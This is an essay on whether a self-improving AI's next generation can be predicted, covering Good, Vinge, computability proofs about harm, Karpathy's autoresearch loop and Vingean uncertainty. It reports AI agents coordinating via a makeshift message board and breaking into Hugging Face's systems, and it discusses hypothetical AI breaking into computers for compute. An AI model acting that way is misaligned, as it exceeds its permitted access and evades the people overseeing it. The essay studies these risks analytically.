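# Can the next generation of a self-improving AI be predicted, and what that means for forecasting an intelligence explosion

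## What would have to be predicted, and by whom

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Computer scientists were speculating about it by the mid-twentieth century. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now work towards it openly, and AI systems already write most of the code at the firms that develop them. The question of whether anyone can predict what such a process will produce is almost as old as the idea itself, and two early texts still shape how people discuss it.

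In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided, Good added, that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

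A machine that designs better than people do can presumably build something better than people could, but it doesn't follow that each new machine will improve on the last by as much as before, let alone more quickly. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes how the philosopher David Chalmers later filled this gap in the argument with the proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If that assumption holds, superintelligence follows after enough steps. Yampolskiy considered it an open problem whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

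Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, which was wrong. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guessed that the first one would "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". That guess looks better so far, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, though none yet meets his definition. He declined to guess about the machines after the first because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

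In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run through the possibilities in their heads and solve it thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would leave humans roughly as far behind as humans left the animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this limit on prediction first, because their job was to extrapolate and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

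Although Vinge held that models break down, he still used several to make forecasts. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, and he predicted much more rapid progress afterwards. He also described what failure would look like, with hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. These forecasts were consistent with his view of models because they covered when the event would come and how fast progress would be afterwards, but not what that progress would produce.

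### What counts as self-improvement

A generation is one model in the sequence, and its successor is the model it helps to build. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last, so that capability rises very steeply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it roughly as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. In their account, AI systems that get better and faster at AI research act as a growing research workforce, which produces better systems that enlarge it further. They focus on software, partly because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

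Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

Self-improvement does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising program that engineers apply to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% better and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. He therefore reserved the word "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself, for example by inventing a faster kind of memory rather than buying more memory. Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this precise in *From Grind to Grasp*, which measures how much work a system needs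 to produce an improvement over itself. It counts a chain of systems as recursively self-improving only if each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. By that test, AI progress could speed up for years without recursive self-improvement, simply because more people and machines are working on it.

Most current writing uses a wider sense of self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, includes any process in which AI aids its own research and development and the improved systems aid it further. This definition covers three different arrangements.

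In the mildest form of AI self-improvement, AI speeds up human researchers, who still decide what to try and what to keep. Software that tunes training settings or helps to lay out chips already does this to a limited extent. Under full automation, AI does all the research and trains a separate successor from scratch. In the third form, a program rewrites itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls full automation the "easy" version and self-rewriting the "hard" one, in which a system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. The post suggests that neural networks may be unable to do the hard version. One commenter objected that these are points on a continuum, and asked how small the human role must be before the process counts as recursive self-improvement.

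The arrangement matters to a forecaster. While people choose the experiments, much of the successor exists as somebody's plan before training starts, and one can ask. Full automation removes that source, although there is still a new model to test before anybody uses it. With a self-rewriting program even the line between one generation and the next gets blurry. (The forum post does make one prediction easy, since it assumes that the goals stay the same. A real system would have to earn that assumption.)

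### Five targets

"Predicting the next generation" can mean at least five things. The examples in the table are invented.

| What one predicts | Example | What a correct prediction looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact design | The successor's code, training data and settings, written out beforehand | An engineer could build the same model from the text |
| The kind of change that improves it | "Most of the gain will come from better training data, not a new architecture" | Taking the new data out again removes most of the gain |
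| Its test scores | "Between 70% and 80% on this test, with 90% confidence" | The score lands in the range, and about nine in ten such forecasts do |
| Its behaviour | "It will leave its assigned task in fewer than one run in a thousand" | The rate that people count in real use stays below that |
| How soon it arrives | "Within six months of the present model" | A model that clears a bar set beforehand exists by that date |

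The exact design is by far the hardest to predict. Someone who knew it and had the hardware could build the model and measure its scores and much of its behaviour. Knowing a score would not be enough to work out the design, because very many designs would produce the same score.

Genewein and colleagues list the kinds of change that may make a successor better: its code and blueprints, the data that earlier systems produced, or a cleverer division of work among many AI agents. One kind can drive improvement without the others. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman chess by learning from its own games while its basic design stayed fixed. Someone could have correctly predicted that data would drive this improvement without knowing any of the moves AlphaZero would play.

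Anybody can check a predicted score against the result, but a score is useful only if the test measures ability well. Genewein and colleagues worry that a self-improvement loop will exhaust its tests, either by reaching the top mark or by finding flaws to exploit. A forecaster could then predict the score correctly but still misjudge what the system can do.

Predicting how an AI system will behave is a separate problem from predicting how capable it will be. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been assigned security tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forecast of the agents' test performance would not have included the break-in.

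A forecast needs to specify what will happen as well as when. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which is at least a claim that can be checked. Vaguer forecasts are harder to score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that there is no commonly agreed measure of how much AI research AI has taken over, so two people could see the same events and disagree about whether the predicted level of automation had been reached.

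### Four predictors

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Vinge wrote that the old rules would be thrown away "from the human point of view", a qualification that readers can easily miss.

An outsider, such as an academic, a government or an investor, works from published scores, prices and what companies choose to disclose. This is enough to draw trend lines but gives little evidence about causes. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their new systems internally first, so a lot of research could become automated without anyone outside seeing it. They also list how a company splits its research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Outsiders would badly need this breakdown and mostly lack it.

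The developer has those figures, the training plan and the results of smaller trial runs, but it can still be surprised. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise "even … the researchers involved", who would think they had only been adjusting some settings.

The present AI, which is helping to build the successor, is the newest member of the group. It can see much of what the developer sees, if the developer lets it. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, at least in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But the AI, like human developers, is forecasting something it helps build, so its forecast is partly a plan. If it chooses the experiments, it has some power to make its own predictions come true.

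Last comes a later observer with far more computing power. This one is mostly a thought experiment, but it shows what kind of thing the unpredictability is. Sunehag separates how long a description something needs from how much work it takes to produce, which he calls its computational depth. Suppose a checking program accepts exactly one string of n zeros and ones, and a search procedure tries the candidates in order. If the right string is the last in the order, the procedure needs 2^n tests. Each correct digit that somebody supplies from the front halves the work, so with k digits given it needs 2^(n−k). For a string of 40 digits that is about 1.1 trillion tests with no hint, and about a million if one already knows the first 20. (A cleverer method might need fewer. The counts belong to this procedure.)

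Nothing in the example is random. The checking program fully determines the answer, yet nobody limited to a million tests and given no hint can find it by this method. Training an AI is somewhat similar. Sunehag observes that a language model's state, inputs, numerical operations and random seed fully determine its output, and in principle the same is true of a training run. An observer with the code, the data, the seeds and a big enough computer could rerun the training and state the exact design of the result, but that design would surprise everybody else at the time. So "unpredictable" always means unpredictable to somebody with certain information and a certain amount of computing power.

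### Talking past each other

Much of the dispute about forecasting self-improvement comes from people addressing different rows of the table. Good predicted the century in which the first machine would arrive and the kind of circuitry it would use, but refused to guess the principles of its successors. Vinge gave a range of dates and said that models of the world afterwards must fail. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts, meaning changes as large as a completely new architecture, yet in the same report they extrapolate the growth of computing power for years ahead. Each of these positions is consistent. Scores may keep rising at the present rate even if nobody can know what a smarter machine will invent.

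They may also really disagree about whether the rows are independent. A forecaster who extends a trend in scores assumes that people or AI systems will keep finding improvements that nobody can yet name. Genewein and colleagues consider forecasts that reach beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", and if that is right, not knowing what kind of change is coming makes the scores and dates uncertain too. But they also report that past gains in the efficiency of AI software came largely from many small changes, with few breakthroughs. If successors improve in the same way, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which inventions will continue it.

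## The argument that predicting the machine's output would make it pointless

Of the five things that someone might try to predict about the next generation, its exact design is the hardest. There is also a short argument that nobody could predict the design without making the machine redundant:

1. People build a self-improving AI to find designs that they do not have.
2. An exact prediction of the design that it will find would be that design.
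3. So anyone who could make the prediction would not need the AI.

If developers need the AI, they cannot predict exactly what it will produce. This can seem too obvious to need an argument, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mention only in passing that predicting every output of an AI system would defeat its purpose. The argument rules out only exact prediction, but it is easy to misapply it to many other kinds.

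### Chess moves and the wheel

The best-known version is about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted move. Kasparov lost the match, so he could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves this way. Vingean unpredictability, named after Vernor Vinge, is the inability to predict an agent's exact choices because it is more capable than the predictor.

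The argument only works if the predictor is reliable. Some chess positions have only one sensible reply, so a club player would have guessed many of Deep Blue's moves. The player would still have lost, because they would have guessed wrong on the moves that decide the game.

The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar argument against the belief that history follows laws that let scholars predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will find out only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history as far as it depends on new knowledge. He also argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods, because by the time it had worked them out they would no longer be in the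 future. He thought some social prediction was still possible, such as an economist saying what would happen under stated conditions.

Alasdair MacIntyre turned Popper's point into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody is going to invent it later.

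Kasparov could see every legal move available to Deep Blue and only needed to know which one it would play, while the Stone Age forecaster doesn't have the idea of a wheel. AI research involves both kinds of ignorance, and how much of each is partly an empirical question.

### Whether the machine finds designs that people lack

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips, gives some evidence. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants submitted 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from an existing paper or software library account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work for a 3-fold one, and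 ideas that originated in the contest for a 1.6-fold one. These factors multiply to give roughly the total. One evaluator sorted the records with an AI's help, so the boundaries between categories are a matter of judgement.

On that count, most of the gain came from existing designs. For the twelfth record, for instance, a contestant switched to FlexAttention, which was newly released software, and got a 30% speed-up. A forecaster who had read about the release could have predicted that switch without inventing anything. But people didn't know beforehand that it would help here, or by how much.

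AI contributions look similar so far. METR found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a human, and judged all four to be imported or adapted ideas of shallow to moderate depth. It also warned that four records are too few to show that AI agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records look much the same. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran coding agents on another track of the speedrun and found them very good at trying out settings and combining known methods. But the agents struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Neither finding is much evidence of what stronger systems will invent.

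Even a shallow contribution can be impossible to name beforehand, though. An agent called Station noticed that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. To predict that Station would repair that setting, somebody would have had to notice the bug, just as in MacIntyre's much larger example, somebody predicting the wheel would have had to conceive of it.

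So a more accurate first premise is that people build the machine to find designs that they either do not have or do not know to be good. The argument still holds, because people who could predict the machine's choice exactly would also know which of the known techniques to use.

### Whether the prediction would be the design

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because someone can have a design without knowing that it works. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool their houses. Without a demonstration or an explanation, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. An eleventh-century forecaster who predicted that a clever machine would produce exactly this sketch would have the design but not know its value, unless they also had good reason to trust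 that the machine's answers work.

To replace the machine, a prediction must therefore include the text of the design and a reason to believe the machine would choose it. For example, a list of every possible chess move includes Deep Blue's next move but doesn't help its opponent predict it.

Somebody who correctly predicted all of a successor AI model's code, data and settings would make the research unnecessary, but they would still have to train the model, which may be the more expensive part.

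### What "could predict" means

The argument's conclusion depends on what "could" means. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or some 36 billion in three minutes. A person with a copy of the program could in principle do the same calculations by hand and arrive at the same move, but at one position a second this would take more than 1,100 years. In that sense a person could predict Deep Blue, but it was still worth building because it found the move in minutes. A pocket calculator is useful for the same reason, although its owner could work out every answer on paper.

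Developers want automated research in large part because it saves time and money. If a machine does in one night what a team would do in a year, its owners don't much care that the team would have ended up with the same design. The conclusion should therefore say that anyone who could make the prediction *with less time and money than the machine needs to find the design* would not need the AI. With this qualification, the conclusion is hard to dispute but much weaker.

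A related argument about self-improvement fails because of the same ambiguity. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sketches a proof that no program can deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, and rewrites its own code until it can. The proof counts the rewriting as part of the program's way of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. Informally, a system that can produce a more intelligent system must already be as capable as the one it produces. By the same reasoning, anyone who can learn French already speaks it, and nobody has ever learned anything. The proof treats being able to solve a problem now and being able to solve it after a year of work as the same ability, but self-improvement is interesting because of what changes during that year.

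An observer with enough computing power to run the machine's program ahead of time is an exception to Vingean unpredictability, because the observer can predict the output without being cleverer than the machine in any other way. The machine is still hardly pointless, since the observer needs a copy of its program to make the prediction. The exception also doesn't help developers much, because a developer that trains its newest model on its largest computers has no larger ones to run the model on in advance.

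Simple domains are another exception. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, at which even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. There are at most 362,880 orders in which two players can fill the nine squares, and a person can learn what matters about all of them. Yampolskiy mentions checkers as a larger game that researchers have solved completely, so that no further intelligence would improve on the solution. Even in a solved game the exact moves may stay open, because several moves are often equally good. A person who knows that perfect play in tic-tac-toe ends in a draw may have no idea which square a perfect player will take first. (Arbital adds that the exception holds only while the player is confined to the game. A program that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.)

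AI research gets complicated quickly. Suppose a model has ten settings, each with two possible values, and testing one combination takes five minutes. Trying all 1,024 combinations takes about three and a half days. With twenty settings it takes about ten years, and with thirty about ten thousand years. Real training code has many more than thirty things somebody could change, and most have more than two possible values.

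Finally, a prediction need not be exact, and it makes the machine redundant only as far as it narrows the search for a design. A forecaster who correctly predicts that the AI will change the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that a model makes as it trains, saves it some searching. But many useful predictions don't narrow the search at all. Predicting that training will get about a tenth faster, for example, doesn't help the AI find the design that achieves this. Similarly, anybody could have been confident that Deep Blue would beat an average club player without being able to name one of its moves.

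A prediction can even identify a single design without giving enough detail to build it. Yampolskiy's own "convergence theory" holds that self-improving systems will all arrive at the same architecture, the smallest program that has the highest possible intelligence. He allows that this fails if intelligence has no upper limit, or if several programs tie for smallest. If he is right, this description fits exactly one program, but no engineer could use it to write a line of the code. Similarly, a Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing the wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

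### The case of autoresearch

An experiment from March 2026 gives some numbers for the difference between naming a design and forecasting its effect. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a program that lets an AI agent experiment on a small language model without supervision. The agent edits the single file that holds the model's design and training settings, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another. The human writes only a page of instructions. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

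Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, left the agent running for two days. It carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, the model trained 11% faster. Kahn noted that this was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was adjusting a much smaller model rather than itself.

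The counts of 700 and 20 come from Kahn's report, but Karpathy's own figures are consistent with the 11%. The larger model belongs to his project *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), which has a public leaderboard of how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The record on 4 March 2026 was 2.02 hours. Karpathy later wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had started from 1.8 hours, which is 10.9% less.

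Suppose two forecasters make predictions before the first round, and one of them names the 20 edits. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes a smaller run of Karpathy's, with the kind of edits such a list would contain. One edit halved the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, another raised one of its learning rates from 0.6 to 0.8, and another added a short warm-up at the start of training. If each of the 700 experiments took five minutes, the search used about 58 hours of training time. A person with a correct list could have typed in the 20 edits over lunch, so that prediction would have made the agent pointless.

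The other forecaster says only that training will get about 11% faster. This is a good prediction, and timing the training can test it, but it doesn't include the code changes needed for the speedup. Somebody still has to run the agent to get those. If anything, the forecast gives the owner a reason to run it, since the result will probably be worth two days of computing.

A forecast of the success rate is not a substitute either. Suppose someone had correctly predicted that 20 of the 700 experiments would succeed, and even had the full list of experiments. They still could not tell from the forecast which 20 would succeed, and there are about 2.5 × 10^38 possible sets of 20.

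None of this makes the total easy to forecast. A person who expected the second round to bring another 11% would have predicted a time of about 1.60 hours, close to the 1.65 Karpathy reported, but this is one case, and he had changed the instructions between rounds. Success rates also vary a lot. The smaller run kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments, or 18%, against about 3% in the run that Kahn described. Kahn also reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on one of his company's models and got a 19% gain from only 37 experiments. Even if a forecast of the total is bad, the reasons have nothing to do with the purpose argument.

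Some readers doubted that the agent was discovering anything. On Hacker News one commenter argued that older statistical search methods would have found most of its edits much faster, and Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something like tuning settings. In the second round he told it to look for ideas in the public code of the NanoGPT speedrun. It returned with new architecture changes as well as more tuning, and some of those changes helped. So a well-read person might have listed them as candidates beforehand. But nobody would have had the 20 edits before running a search, even if a faster method would have been a better machine for the job.

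### The halting problem and a proof about harm

The purpose argument leaves open whether there is an undiscovered way to predict the machine's output with little computation. Some researchers have tried to settle this question with computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer. Its basic result goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s and concerns the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

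No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. Then it would be possible to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

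Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), whose argument Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise, extended this to the safety of AI. The extension goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a checker S which can say, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program that runs M on x and does nothing else unless M stops. If M stops, the new program starts hurting people.
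3. The new program is harmful if M stops on x, and harmless if M runs forever.
4. So by asking S about the new program, anyone could find out whether M stops on x.
5. As M and x could be anything, S would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So S cannot exist.

The same steps work for properties other than hurting people. They show that no checker can recognise programs that print a prime number or design a better AI. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this result. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so a procedure can still count the lines in any program.

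### From all programs to one program

These proofs rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it will stop. For any single program with a fixed input, some procedure gives the right answer about halting, because either "always say yes" or "always say no" must be correct. People may not know which one, but Turing's result doesn't imply that they can never find out.

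Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the point with calculators. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator on every input, for the same reason that no general method can detect harm, and yet engineers build reliable calculators. They build a program whose behaviour they understand and never have to judge an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy accepts something similar in his paper on the limits of self-improvement, where he notes that programs which people design with a specific goal in mind avoid the problems with Rice's theorem. (He thinks that other difficulties remain, such as deciding whether a program that has got better at chess and worse at poker has improved.)

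A time limit removes the halting problem. Each training run in autoresearch ends after five minutes, so a procedure can always settle whether a given edit improves the score in that time, by training the model and checking the score. Karpathy's agent did this about 700 times. The 20 edits were hard to name in advance because finding them took a lot of computation, and mathematics does not rule out a search that takes less. The same holds for any AI project with a deadline and a finite computer. The purpose argument is informal, but it is closer to the developer's actual difficulty than the halting problem is.

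Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the calculator objection but reply that it helps less than it seems to. They argue that anyone who claims an AI system is safe ought to show it, and that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues means this is strictly possible only for systems that cannot run every possible program. A highly intelligent system probably could run any program, at least if it had external memory, and they cite work suggesting that language models already can. They conclude that complex computation is unpredictable by default, so engineers have to show that the system they built is an exception.

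The point about who has to prove what is fair, but the rest of the reply proves less than it appears to. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still predict that its calculator will add correctly. The important question is whether the behaviour being predicted depends on the outcome of some arbitrary program, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say when they describe the class of AI systems that escapes the proof. An AI that does research is an awkward case because it writes new programs, runs them and uses the results to decide what to do next, so its next design depends on programs that nobody has run before. Its developers can limit how long those programs run and what they can access, but they can't know the results beforehand.

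### Arguments about superior intelligence

Results about all programs prove little about any one of them, so defenders of unpredictability have also argued directly from intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020) gives a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

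This argument extends the Deep Blue argument beyond chess, and the same exceptions apply. A person who needs a thousand years to work out each decision can't make the same decisions in any useful sense, so predicting them accurately would not make that person as smart as the machine. Nor does a person become smarter by running a copy of the machine on a faster computer to predict it. The proof also applies only to someone who can predict all the decisions, so it allows for predicting nine out of ten, as long as the machine's superior intelligence shows in the tenth.

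Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, and he says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, which shows that the large-scale behaviour of some processes can be predicted even when nobody can predict their full detail without simulating every step. He also quotes the argument that if chemists have understood the rules of chemistry correctly, no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. This prediction would hold for a superintelligence, and we can make it without knowing any of the superintelligence's ideas.

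He is less convincing when he proposes, as a rule of thumb for measuring unpredictability, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Arbital points out that a program can be less capable than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches possibilities that humans find hard to handle. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence. If the AI's latest design surprises a developer, it may be a brilliant idea or a mistake.

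Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a different argument, which they describe as less rigorous and intend to apply to each highly intelligent system separately. Their first premise is that no intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation (its weighing of reasons for and against something) before deliberating. The second is that if a reasonably simple procedure could predict whether the system's behaviour will be safe, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result early. Together these premises imply that no such procedure exists.

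The first premise is close to what Popper said about scientific predictors. Yampolskiy writes, "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." He argues that a system needs all of its memory to simulate itself exactly, which leaves no room to record the answer. Any added memory becomes part of the system, so the simulation has to include that too. This is a good reason to doubt exact self-simulation, but not to doubt that a system can make rougher predictions about itself, as people do when they say what they will probably order at a restaurant.

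Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they have no proof of the first premise and rely on its plausibility. They also agree that an outsider who knew enough about a mind's workings could in principle predict its decisions, though they think this would take much more computing than the deliberation itself. The premise seems plausible for exact decisions. But their conclusion is about safety, which only requires the result to fall within some acceptable range, and for predictions of that kind the premise looks false. A chess program that considers only legal moves can predict with certainty, before comparing any of them, that its next move will be legal. This prediction does not shorten its deliberation. Whether anybody can restrict the output of a much more capable system in the same way is a hard question, and would be even if every program halted, because "harmless" is far more difficult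 to define than "legal in chess".

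## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

Predicting that a strong chess program will win is nearly as safe as predicting that its next move will be legal, and much more informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, give the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. On *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they could not predict Stockfish's moves in a match against them but could easily predict that it would win. They likewise expect that as AI systems that act in the world get smarter, their exact actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will reach whatever they are steering towards.

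Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure of a capable agent's steps while being confident of the result they lead to. The two are compatible, even though the moves of a game determine who wins. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance, at each turn, that Stockfish will play a move that looks to them like a mistake. Over 40 moves they expect about two of these. Suppose another player picks each move at random, using the forecaster's probabilities for Stockfish's moves. In any position, the forecaster makes the same prediction about both players' next move. But the random player's apparent mistakes will mostly be real ones, which a strong opponent will punish, while Stockfish's are probably good moves that the forecaster failed to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them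 all out, so a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence about those consequences.

To predict the winner, the forecaster has to know the program's goal. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, and a program built for that variant would be very good at losing ordinary games. The program also has to be stronger than its opponent, since nobody can confidently name the winner when Stockfish plays a copy of itself. Finally, the goal has to be reachable. Stockfish can't win with only its king left, however well it plays.

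### Applying this to an AI that builds AI

Karpathy's autoresearch agent meets these conditions fairly well. It tries to improve a small model's score after five minutes of training, and it has a record of finding edits that help. It is less certain that a better score is still reachable, because the easy improvements will eventually run out. Even so, a forecaster could be fairly confident that the final version of the model would score higher than the first.

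This forecast doesn't depend much on what the agent wants. The procedure discards every edit that fails to improve the score, so the final version should do at least as well as the first, apart from measurement noise. The same applies to a company that trains an AI by rewarding it when the models it builds score well, and only releases a successor that beats the previous model. The search may not produce a successor, but any the company releases will score higher on whatever it measured.

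The forecast covers only properties that were rewarded. Autoresearch's score doesn't favour a model that would keep improving after the five minutes are up, or one that would refuse to help with a crime. Some unrewarded properties may improve along with the score. Karpathy's 20 edits also helped a larger model, but he only knew this after trying them. Others may get worse or stay the same, and a successor may also pick up traits from the model that produced its training data.

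### Whether knowing the goal is enough

Behaviour that nobody rewarded matters a great deal for safety. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting what an AI system will do is a more basic problem than giving it good goals, because knowing that a system is safe requires predicting whether its behaviour will tend to produce acceptable outcomes, such as humanity's survival. But they think that intelligence makes a system harder to predict, partly because an intelligent system itself uses better methods of prediction. That would make the systems whose safety matters most the hardest to check.

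An obvious reply is that knowing the goal is enough. Nobody needs to know the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, if they know that it will bring the program closer to winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this reply fallacious because it assumes that people can know the goal without predicting behaviour. They consider three accounts of what a goal is:

- A goal may be a summary of behaviour. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To know whether an AI wants to hurt people, one would then have to know whether it tends to hurt them, which was the original question.
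- A goal may be something that a system learns in training. Suppose that a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers may think that it has learned to solve labyrinths, until somebody gives it red paint and it paints the whole floor.
- Engineers may write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the problem, but they call it a "technological fantasy" for the kind of AI that companies are building.

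I put less weight on the charge of circularity than they do. Predicting that rabbits will eat carrots tomorrow because they ate them yesterday is ordinary inference from experience. Such inference becomes difficult when circumstances change, as they do when the robot gets the paint, and for a self-improving AI they would change with every generation.

Their objection does show that Stockfish is a favourable example. Its programmers wrote the rules of checkmate into it, so its goal is known. With an AI trained to do research, people know what they rewarded but not necessarily what the AI aims at. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by saying that a smart AI will reach "whatever destination" it was steering towards.

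Safety also depends on the steps an AI takes to reach a result. A spectator can be sure that Stockfish will beat an amateur without knowing whether it will sacrifice its queen. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that an AI will produce a better successor without knowing whether it will break into another company's computers to get the processing power.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want any probabilistic forecast of safety to come with a provable margin of error, which they doubt is possible. They rely partly on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that anything able to keep a highly intelligent AI under control would have to be about as complex as the AI, and might need just as much checking. This inference seems too quick, because how detailed the model must be depends on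 what is being regulated. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm while registering only whether the room is too cold. It is an open question whether a simple model of an AI could be enough to prevent serious harm.

### Vinge's principle

A builder who knows exactly what the successor should achieve still faces Vingean unpredictability. According to Vinge's principle, whoever builds an agent must usually approve its design without knowing its exact future choices. This applies equally to people who build an AI, an AI that builds another, and a program that rewrites itself.

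The builder can still check statements that cover all the choices at once. Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves, but they could read the code and confirm that in any position it would play the move its search rated highest. Similarly, somebody could inspect a robot and confirm that its motors start only when its software has produced a valid safety proof, without predicting any of its movements. In logic, such statements refer to the successor's particular actions only through quantifiers, such as "for every action".

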